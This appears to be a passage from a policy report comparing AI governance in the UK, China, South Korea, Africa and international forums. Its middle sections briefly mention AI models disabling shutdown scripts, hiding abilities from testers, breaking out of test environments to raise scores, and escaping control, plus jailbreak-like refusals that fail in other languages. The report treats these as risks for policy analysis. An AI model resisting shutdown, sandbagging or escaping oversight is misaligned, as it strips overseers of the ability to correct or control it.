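Labour had promised a law on the other concern. Its 2024 election manifesto offered "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that year included a similar commitment. The government had still not introduced such a law by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had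 not used it.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), his reason was that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI more intellectually capable than humans. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

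John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Developers may train models on material they own or have licensed. If they use other people's work without permission, they risk being sued but are unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright law also gives little protection against models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. A company could therefore build a dangerous system abroad and offer it to British customers without facing the obstacles Narayan described.

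On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government help. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

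A ban on developing superintelligence has to take effect before the system exists, so officials would need to recognise a dangerous project in its early stages. A ban would also do little about most social change. For example, software used to discipline warehouse workers and models that do the work of trainee accountants are both far from superintelligent.

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published its report six days after he introduced his bill. The report represents the whole committee, but he evidently saw no conflict between a ban on superintelligence and a separate law on present harms. If Parliament passed both, Britain's laws would be rather like Varland's.

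Breese saw more of a conflict, describing legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and addressing present harm, such as effects on mental health and a false intelligence report, produced with AI, that could have led to war. The report is an awkward example of present harm, since a war started by mistake would be a sudden catastrophe. The human rights committee complained instead that the government had concentrated on economic growth, which the committee saw as the main priority competing with rights.

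Narayan did not rule out legislation entirely. In a letter on 23 September to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) said ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

### Ten gaps and five approaches

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report praises the institute but argues that voluntary cooperation is not enough. A company can refuse to show the institute a new model before release or to disclose an incident. If the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, the institute cannot make the company act.

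The committee identified ten gaps in the British system, which fall into four groups:

| Purpose | What the UK lacks |
|---|---|
| Deciding what is acceptable | Definitions of harms and risk thresholds |
| Finding out about risks | Legal powers of access to models; independent checks on safety claims; safety evidence before release; compulsory incident reports; enough protection for whistleblowers |
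| Containing or stopping a model | Enough control over training and over use inside the company; power to restrict or halt deployment; strong safeguards for irreversible releases |
| Compensating victims | Adequate rules on liability and redress |

"Irreversible" here refers mainly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are hard to control after release.

To fill these gaps, the committee thought five "interlocking" approaches might be necessary: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention. It said each had limitations and none was sufficient alone because the risks were multiplying. It also pointed out that AI's full potential is still unclear and that American and Chinese companies, beyond the reach of UK law, develop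 most of the leading models.

Each of the five measures would have limits if an American company's agent escaped from a test, got into a British benefits office and corrupted its records, so that thousands of people missed their rent. Targeted rules might not cover such an escape. A duty to prevent harm would be hard to enforce against a company with no British office. Digital rights could help claimants get compensation, but only after the harm. Criminal penalties would not apply if nobody had meant to misuse the agent, and a convention would help only if the United States had joined it. Together, the five would leave fewer ways for such an accident to happen or go uncompensated.

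The committee asked the government for one strategy covering both concerns, to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. But the five approaches would require several legal texts, and the committee's summary does not propose a single regulator for them.

The duty to prevent harm could also join the two concerns at the tightest level, depending on how harm is defined. If the definition included discrimination or damage to democracy as well as weapons, developers would owe a single duty covering both concerns, much as they do under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. Legislators would then face the same argument about which social harms a developer can be expected to prevent. The committee asked for risk thresholds in the plural, which suggests it did not want one threshold for everything.

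The ten gaps largely leave out job losses. Most concern knowledge of dangerous models or the power to stop them, neither of which would help a trainee whose employer no longer needs her. The committee took evidence on the future of the workforce in April and plans further reports, so it may have left the subject for later. For now, its strategy would cover catastrophic risk and digital rights together, but not changes in work.

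### The Prime Minister's position on 30 November

Burnham gave his position to senior MPs on the Commons Liaison Committee twelve days later. The day before, he had received a letter from the AI Security Institute and asked the institute to publish it. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the letter's central warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability "to oversee and control them". The institute's leaders called this highly uncertain, but they also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun.

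The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that Burnham wanted other countries to accept, and that he planned to pursue through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
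- AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The first three largely overlap with the committee's ten gaps, as Byrne pointed out at the hearing (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). None of the four mentions unemployment or discrimination, though Burnham said that elected governments should shape AI's future and that it could create good jobs. He also announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair, to pursue AI's opportunities while managing it safely. Ministers could use the Cabinet committee to plan for both concerns, although its stated purpose mentions only opportunities and safety.

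A recent cyberattack had connected the two concerns. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the attack had forced services offline the previous week at the work and pensions ministry, which pays benefits. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. The ministry's ability to keep paying people matters whether an attacker disrupts its services or officials have to switch off a model, as in the interaction argument.

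The government's legislative response was a cyber security bill with tougher rules for services such as health, energy and water and a requirement to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should also cover government services. They offered AI developers independent testing by the institute and asked them to be transparent, but announced no bill on frontier models. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that people at the companies had told him intervention was needed. Nothing he announced that day would give the institute the power to see a model if a company refused.

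## China, South Korea and states without frontier developers

China has one official catalogue of AI risks that covers both catastrophic risk and social change, but it has no legal force, and China makes its binding rules one issue at a time. South Korea has one statute that sets duties for high-stakes uses of AI and for very large models. Most other countries have no company that trains frontier models, so much of what they might want to govern happens abroad.

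### China's catalogue of risks

TC260, a committee that writes China's technical standards on cybersecurity, has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, guides the work. The first version divided risks into inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology, and application risks, which come from its use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European office that follows Chinese standards. Version 2.0 added derivative risks, which are wider effects on society and the environment.

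TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes. Loss of control appears in all of them, and so do social harms:

| Class | Loss of control | Social harm |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models that disable shutdown scripts or hide their abilities from testers | Biased or discriminatory outputs |
| Application | Agents that exceed their permissions or start cyberattacks on their own | Emotional dependence on companion robots |
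| Derivative | AI that escapes human control altogether | Disruption of social structures, culture and ethics |

The entry on shutdown draws on industry reports, which also describe models breaking out of test environments to improve their scores.

The derivative class includes both changes in work and the most extreme form of loss of control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily, quotes the relevant passages of version 2.0. According to these passages, "the value of labor is weakened" and demand for traditional labour falls as capital, technology and data gain importance. AI is also upending conventional views on employment, childbirth and education, and a future AI might copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. All of these could affect a whole society, though at very different speeds.

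China's framework pairs risks with countermeasures, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes several from version 2.0. To keep terrorists from learning about weapons, developers should leave sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical data out of training. This would help only in part because, according to the framework itself, a model can also retrieve such knowledge from outside sources. To prevent loss of control, people should make the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

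This method is poorly suited to changes in work, because a circuit breaker that can stop an agent from deleting files can't restore demand for bookkeepers. According to its contents list, version 3.0 has about one page on technical countermeasures for all derivative risks and nine pages in an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Page counts are a crude measure, but the imbalance resembles the one in GAAIA, the American draft bill.

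Version 2.0 also introduced a single scale with five grades, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A shop's chatbot and a province's benefits system might run on the same model, but the benefits system would score higher on the last two factors. TC260 wants each sector's regulator to adapt the scale to its own field, so thresholds and duties can still differ between sectors.

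### Binding rules, one issue at a time

The catalogue has some practical force even though no company has to follow it. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview republished by a Hangzhou news site, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called the framework a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Parts of it may also become law. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

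The main binding rules deal with particular products and problems:

| Rules | In force since | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Feeds and rankings, with some protection for workers whose jobs an app assigns |
| "Deep synthesis" | January 2023 | Artificial faces, voices and other synthetic media |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | What public chatbots and similar services may produce |
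| Labelling | September 2025 | Marks on AI-generated content |

None of these four sets a computing power threshold or requires developers to test for loss of control. The first covers workers managed by an algorithm, but not those replaced by AI.

China therefore joins the two concerns clearly only at the level of strategy. The CAC is involved in both the catalogue and the binding rules, but it doesn't regulate everything in both areas. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least seven other bodies with a role in AI safety, including the ministries for industry, science and public security and the army. Legislators have also avoided a general AI law so far. An amendment to the cybersecurity law mentioned AI without giving developers new duties, and *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, interpreted this as a wider preference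 for adding AI provisions to existing laws. The newsletter also reported that experts had drafted comprehensive AI laws by October 2026, but these drafts are still far from becoming statutes.

A catalogue of nearly thirty risks also does little to show which should come first. A prominent state-affiliated think tank accepted that highly general AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. Later, in February 2026, a think tank under the industry ministry added loss of control, deception and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, AI Safety in China reported. A CAC official told state media in September that China still urgently needed routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*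 (2026) on 央广网, China National Radio's website.

### What "safety" covers, and whom it protects

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and TC260 uses it in both senses. Version 3.0 calls for prompt action on risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. Its list of inherent risks includes invented answers, leaks of personal data, and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. An American chip restriction and a model that resists shutdown therefore fall into the same class of "safety" risk, although they have almost no technical fixes in common.

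Defining safety this broadly can serve political control. If safety includes protecting the social order, and new views on childbirth threaten that order, then a chatbot that tells a young woman she needn't have children is unsafe. So is one that explains how to organise a strike. Officials don't have to show that either chatbot harmed anyone, and they can treat almost anything as a threat to order.

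China's binding rules give good grounds for the worry. Sheehan and Singer say that the main reason for these rules has been control over politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and effects on labour as secondary concerns. The generative AI rules require services to uphold "core socialist values". They also observe that AI that escaped human control would escape the Communist Party's control too. A one-click control gives power over a model to whoever operates it, and that person could be the would-be autocrat whom others fear.

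But the rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI came before version 1.0, so the joint catalogue did not create this censorship. Separate texts on pathogens and jobs would leave those rules in place. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory quoted by Jiang, says the framework aims to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. A government could use censorship to pursue social stability whether or not it also listed long-term survival as an aim.

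The objection matters more for a country considering copying the Chinese categories into law. The EU's phrase "society as a whole" is about as broad as "social order", but a developer can challenge the European Commission's reading before an independent court. Drafters can also avoid such broad phrases. A rule about refused benefits or notice of dismissal gives an official far less room for interpretation than a rule about social stability.

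### South Korea's single statute

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, merging 19 bills, and the act came into force on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it sets duties for both sensitive uses and very large models in one law.

The first set of duties covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights in any of ten listed areas. These include hiring, loans, school assessment and eligibility for public services, as well as energy, drinking water and nuclear facilities. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications must tell applicants. The company responsible for the system must also have a plan for managing its risks, be able to explain the main criteria behind its results as far as technically possible, have a person supervise it and keep records.

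The same article would apply to software that helps to run a nuclear plant. It therefore imposes the same duties for some sudden dangers and some slow social ones, which should work badly if the argument from different thresholds is right. It can work here because the threshold is a list of uses and the duties are mostly procedural, such as writing a plan and appointing a supervisor, which nearly any organisation can do. But the Act itself does not specify how safe a reactor's software or how fair a loan decision has to be.

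A second set of duties applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set by enforcement decree and about the same as California's. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act doesn't list which risks they must consider, so the ministry largely decides, through its guidance, whether the duty covers risks to elections as well as risks from pathogens.

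The Act deals with job losses only through the national AI plan it requires every three years. The plan has to address changes in education, labour, the economy and culture, but the Act gives employers no obligations to trainees they replace with AI.

South Korea's penalties are far lower than the EU's. The ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to tell users about high-impact or generative AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that skips its risk assessment can be fined only if it then disobeys such an order.

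The ministry also promised at least a year without fines after the Act took effect. That period had not ended by early December 2026, so the penalties were still untested. Enforcement may remain lenient afterwards because the ministry is also responsible for promoting the AI industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it.

South Korea thus addresses both concerns through one strategy, one law and, for the most part, one regulator, and the law's duty on high-impact AI covers part of both. The Act shows that one statute can address both concerns, but it is weaker evidence that a legislature could pass strict duties for both together, because it requires so little of companies.

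### Where the models come from abroad

If a country with no frontier developers copied the South Korean Act, its banks, hospitals and ministries would immediately have new duties, but no company there would cross the computing threshold.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of African AI policy, helps to explain what a country without frontier developers can govern. It divides AI safety into two kinds. Proximate safety concerns near-term, fairly tractable risks from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. Structural safety concerns longer-term risks from more capable systems, including the concentration of power in a few states or companies, weaker democratic accountability, and AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare.

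The division between proximate and structural risks does not match the one between catastrophic risk and social change. A misaligned superintelligence and an over-powerful company both count as structural, while job losses count as proximate. Iluobe and Selvan say they follow Zwetsloot and Dafoe's use of "structural", but their use differs, because a system that pursues the wrong goals would often count as an accident under the older scheme. The new division is useful mainly because it separates risks by who can act on them. National regulators can do something about proximate risks with familiar tools, whereas Iluobe and Selvan argue that no country can handle structural risks alone.

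Researchers read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten African governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, along with AI strategies from thirteen countries and the Union. They rated each country's documents for tone and for their emphasis on development and safety. Every national strategy scored high on development. Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies also scored high on safety, while four others scored medium-high, South Africa's scored medium and the remaining six scored low. Governments' statements about safety were mostly about privacy, disinformation, bias, cybersecurity and jobs.

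These ratings measure what governments write and say. Ethiopia, for instance, scored medium-high on safety for its strategy but low for its speeches and statements. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that governments tend to promise more in their strategies than they can deliver, and that language barriers kept some material out of the sample.

The finding that governments neglect structural risks also depends on how the risks are classified. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms. Iluobe and Selvan mention both in their account of proximate concerns, yet they list technological dependency and concentrated power as structural risks. By their own definition, Kenya seems to have begun addressing structural risks. The conclusion that these risks seemingly get no attention is therefore too strong, though the evidence does suggest that they get little.

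One explanation is that poor countries have more urgent problems. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has said that Africa should not talk about AI while people lack electricity. Iluobe and Selvan answer that many of the risks are already present. Altered audio and social media bots inflamed ethnic tensions around Kenya's 2022 election, and OpenAI has documented attempts to use generative AI to influence a presidential election in Ghana. These examples are a good reply for proximate risks, but they are weaker evidence that a ministry with three AI specialists should have them work on superintelligence. Their claim that the trade-off between innovation and safety is "largely artificial" also goes further than a study of speeches can support.

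A country that imports AI models still has a practical reason to plan for both catastrophic risk and social change, because another government's safety decision can disrupt its public services. The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 could have done this. A benefits office abroad that relied on the model would have needed another way to calculate payments by the next morning. Its government could not have prevented the withdrawal, but it could have required the office to keep trained staff or a second supplier. A national strategy that left catastrophic risk to the countries that build the models might easily overlook the need for such backups.

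A shared strategy is therefore useful for a state without frontier developers and takes little effort. A joint statute can also work if most of its duties fall on the local organisations that use AI. Duties on foreign developers are harder to enforce. South Korea's Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users, and requires large foreign providers without a Korean office to appoint a local representative. A company might accept these rules to keep its South Korean customers, but leave a much smaller market that imposed them. Governments can still set conditions as buyers. For example, a contract for a hospital system could require the supplier to report failures and give a year's notice before withdrawing the model.

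Countries that import AI models will also depend on foreign rules unless they act. Iluobe and Selvan call this "governance dependency". They report that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and cite research finding that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions, partly because of the number of languages spoken there. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hausa. Neighbouring countries could share the cost of testing for such failures, and the same testers could check whether the model gives voters false information in Hausa.

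## International bodies: how wide an agreement should be

A government whose banks and hospitals run on foreign models may want a say in the rules for those models, and an international agreement is one way to get it. An agreement can be wide in the subjects it covers or in the countries it includes. Negotiators sometimes add subjects to attract more countries, since a country that worries little about runaway AI may still sign an agreement that also offers it computing power.

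### When a package helps

Issue linkage means negotiating several issues as one package, so that a party can accept a loss on one in exchange for a gain on another. In a hypothetical example, State A has frontier developers and wants every country to accept safety limits on powerful models. State B is short of chips and expertise, and wants A to share the benefits of AI. Each state compares any proposal with having no agreement, which it values at 0.

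| Proposal | Worth to A | Worth to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limits alone | +5 | −2 | B refuses |
| Sharing benefits alone | −2 | +5 | A refuses |
| Both | +3 | +3 | Both sign |
| Both, and A lifts its controls on chip exports (−4 to A, +1 to B) | −1 | +4 | A refuses |

The first two issues would each be vetoed on their own, but linking them produces an agreement. If the third issue is added, that agreement fails and B does not get the 3 it could have had.

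B might offer A another concession in return for its consent. But the three issues together are worth only 3, compared with 6 for the first two. If B gave up something worth 2, A would end with 1 and B with 2, so both would have done better to leave chip exports out. If lifting the controls were worth 7 to B instead of 1, B could make a concession worth 5, leaving A with 4 and itself with 5. Adding a subject therefore helps when some countries gain more from it than the others lose, and the winners have some way to compensate the losers.

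The example also depends on A placing a high value on safety limits. If A elects a government that values them at only 1, the original package is worth −1 to A and the deal collapses, even though B's preferences have not changed.

B also has to trust A. If B accepts the limits at once and A promises computing power over ten years, A may stop delivering in the third year. A could instead release the computing power in yearly instalments, while inspectors check each year that B is keeping to the limits.

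The arithmetic would also work if one of the issues had nothing to do with AI. Country A could offer B debt relief, for example. Linkage is a reason to combine subjects on which countries' gains differ, which is not quite a reason to combine catastrophic risk with social change. Sharing chips and models is part of social change because it affects how AI's wealth and power are distributed between countries, but it would do little for a trainee accountant in either country.

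Real priorities partly resemble those in the example. In UN consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies and academics, put safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing*. But most of those other groups have no chips to trade. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as dependent on technology they neither develop nor fully control, and facing a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. A large bargain over access would need the United States or China to offer it.

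### Four summits

The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, had a narrow scope. O'Sullivan (2023), in *AI Safety Summit*, expected leaders to focus on risks at the frontier of AI development, including risks from powerful systems that might be hard to foresee. In the Bletchley Declaration, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, but most of its practical commitments concerned frontier models.

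The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the narrow focus because existing systems were causing harm. It also pointed out that there was no agreed test for a "frontier" model, and that some people in the industry claimed no system then in use qualified. If they were right, a rule limited to frontier AI would not have covered any system in use at the time.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". Sixteen companies, including one from China, also promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise was voluntary but more specific than anything companies had accepted at Bletchley.

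The Paris summit of February 2025 dropped "safety" from its title and was called the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries supported its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which emphasised access, the future of work and the environment, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

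New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a declaration about spreading AI's benefits, with secure and trusted AI as one of seven themes. The United States was back among the signatories, but the declaration's initiatives were voluntary, and it required so little that a government could sign without changing anything. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

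### Two scientific reports

The countries at Bletchley also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio. Its scope has narrowed while that of the summits has widened. The first full edition, in January 2025, covered weapons, loss of control and jobs, and had separate chapters on bias, privacy, copyright, market concentration and environmental costs. The second, in February 2026, concentrated on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped those five chapters. It still covered jobs, and it added a chapter on human autonomy, which includes reliance on AI.

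The narrower 2026 edition still treats the two concerns together. It covers both pathogens and entry-level jobs, but has much less on discrimination or the power of a few companies. The United States declined to back it despite the narrower scope.

The UN has a broader scientific body. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any country. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. They produce an annual report that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The United States voted against the list of members, although two of the members are American.

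Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its first findings, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), cover both catastrophic risk and social change. The panel warned that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also warned that AI could displace workers, shift wealth from labour to capital and weaken the shared reality that democratic debate needs.

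The panel's evidence on these subjects varies in strength. In laboratory settings, researchers have seen AI systems violate safety instructions to avoid being shut down. On work, the panel warned that AI could widen inequality if countries don't invest in skills and labour-market institutions. As a reason for hope, it noted that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were of kinds that did not exist in 1945. But those kinds of work emerged over decades, and a bookkeeper dismissed in 2027 may not be able to wait that long.

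The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", meaning that by the time governments have good evidence, it may be too late to act on it. The dilemma applies to sudden changes and to slow ones, such as the benefits office losing its last skilled staff. A broad report can show ministers that the two problems share this dilemma without requiring one law for both.

A broader mandate makes the UN AI panel's independence harder to protect, because more governments have something to lose from its findings. A country may not mind the panel's conclusions about shutdown tests but object strongly to a chapter on surveillance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that governments need scientific advice attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence.

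### A treaty on rights and democracy

None of the summit declarations is binding. The main binding text is a framework convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the Council opened it for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may join, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. A state that has signed must still ratify the treaty before it is obliged to carry it out, and the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members.

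The convention obliges states to protect equality, privacy and the integrity of democratic processes when public authorities use AI. If a benefits office refuses someone's claim based on a model's output, that person should be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest the decision. States must also manage AI's risks to rights and democracy, and consider whether to ban uses incompatible with them.

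Negotiators made the convention's duties flexible so that more states would join. Each state must address the risks from private companies, but can do so either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also doesn't cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy. That exception might apply if an AI agent escaped from a test and corrupted a ministry's records, but the convention has no specific provision on escapes, no computing threshold and no compulsory test for pathogens.

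The convention therefore mostly covers social change, and only part of it, since it gives workers no general protection against being replaced by AI. It does show that countries can agree on a binding text about AI and democracy without first agreeing about superintelligence.

### The UN Dialogue

The resolution that created the scientific panel also set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every UN member. The UN General Assembly gave it seven themes, including safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, gaps in countries' capacity, and the social and economic effects of AI. Each Dialogue lasts at most two days, which leaves less than a third of a day per theme on average. The mandate excludes military AI, so it covers a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen but not the use of AI to find another state's nuclear submarines.

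The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. IISD reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The co-chairs' summary, as CADE describes it, often mentions the divide between rich and poor countries, human rights and the protection of children.

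EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared countries' statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, didn't mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Turkey. Access to AI, and the ability to set conditions on that access, was the only theme in all the statements. The countries said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security.

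The Dialogue is weak support for the idea that countries would accept safety limits in exchange for access. Many countries want access, but the Dialogue has no procedure for trading it for anything, so a government can ask for computing power and ignore the session on safety.

The Dialogue has one chance to produce something more definite. Before its second meeting, in New York in May 2027, its new co-chairs must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on which areas of AI governance come first. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they use the scientific panel's work to guide these consultations. The General Assembly may then reconsider the future of both the Dialogue and the panel in its session beginning in September 2027.

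| Body or text | Subjects | Participants | Legal force | Level of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Mostly frontier risks | 28 countries and the EU | None | Strategy |
| Paris statement | Mostly access, work and the environment | About 60 countries, without the US or UK | None | Strategy |
| New Delhi declaration | Mostly access and growth, with some security | More than 80 countries | None | Strategy |
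| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Frontier risks, including jobs and autonomy | Experts, many nominated by governments | None | Shared evidence only |
| Council of Europe convention | Rights, democracy and the rule of law | Any state may seek to join | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | None, since it barely covers catastrophe |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Both concerns, outside military use | 40 experts; all UN members | None | Strategy at most |

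The international bodies that most fully cover both catastrophic AI risk and AI-driven social change cannot make binding rules. Their breadth may not be the reason, since the Bletchley Declaration was narrow and was not binding either.

### Whether wider summits did less about catastrophe

People worried about catastrophe sometimes cite the summits as proof that a wide agenda crowds out their concern. Governments wrote of catastrophic harm at Bletchley but gave far more space to access and growth in Paris and New Delhi. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement also fits the claim, since one of its two complaints was that the statement neglected national security.

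The Seoul summit suggests that a wider agenda does not inevitably weaken work on catastrophic risk. Governments had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda there, yet companies promised at the same summit to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Seoul seems to have achieved no less than Bletchley, where the agenda was narrower.

The American election probably affected the Paris summit more than the breadth of its agenda did. Donald Trump had returned to the presidency three weeks earlier. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* interprets the meeting as a commitment to faster AI development and an adjustment to post-election politics, with less support for regulation. Vice President Vance objected to heavy regulation in general, so a summit devoted entirely to pathogens and loss of control would have faced the same opposition. France, the host, also had commercial motives.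 It used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI, which it would presumably have wanted whatever the declaration covered.

The wider summits also didn't involve the kind of bargaining that issue linkage requires. Nobody in Paris accepted limits on models in return for computing power. The declarations listed several subjects together, and a government could support them all while giving up little. Linkage might have worked better, but nobody tried it, so the summits aren't evidence that it would have.

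Widening the summits' agenda probably reduced the time and prominence given to catastrophic risk. It is much less likely to have prevented a binding agreement, since none was close in 2023 or 2024. New editions of the *International AI Safety Report* came out before both the Paris and New Delhi summits, so technical work could continue while leaders discussed other subjects.

### A framework centred on the United Nations

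China has been the main advocate of a broad global framework. It issued a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and an action plan in 2025, and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China's declared principle of balancing development with safety suits many governments that want to build capacity first.

Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) develop a similar idea in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, written for the World Internet Conference. Zeng Yi works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, and their contributors include staff of Alibaba, Tencent and Nokia's Shanghai business. They want a system centred on the UN that prevents major global risks, gives all countries a fair chance to develop and use AI, and represents poorer countries properly. They argue that AI's effects cross borders too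 easily for one country's rules to contain them, and look to international arrangements in other fields for models.

They support this partly with figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which show that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 to more than 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. The OECD's monitor draws on news reports, so some of the increase reflects greater press interest. Most of the incidents involve issues such as digital security, privacy and accountability, which governments can do a good deal to address at home. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that AI causes many problems than that all of those problems need a global institution.

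The case for a global agreement is stronger for harms that cross borders. A pathogen or an escaped AI agent can reach any country, so safety in one place depends on developers elsewhere. But a government can retrain bookkeepers or keep a human official in every benefits office without other countries' cooperation. It needs that cooperation mainly when the money or the models are abroad, for instance to tax a foreign developer's profits or get access to its systems. A global agreement could therefore include few rules about work and leave each country free to adopt many of its own.

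Zeng and colleagues also criticise export controls and "technological blockades", which they say narrow the space for cooperation. They may be right, but export controls are the kind of third issue that made State A refuse. The American government treats its lead over China as a matter of national security, and it would probably stay out of a framework that made it give up chip controls in exchange for shared safety rules. Negotiators could leave the controls to separate talks, unless China valued their removal highly enough to offer a large concession in return.

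### The Manchester Compact

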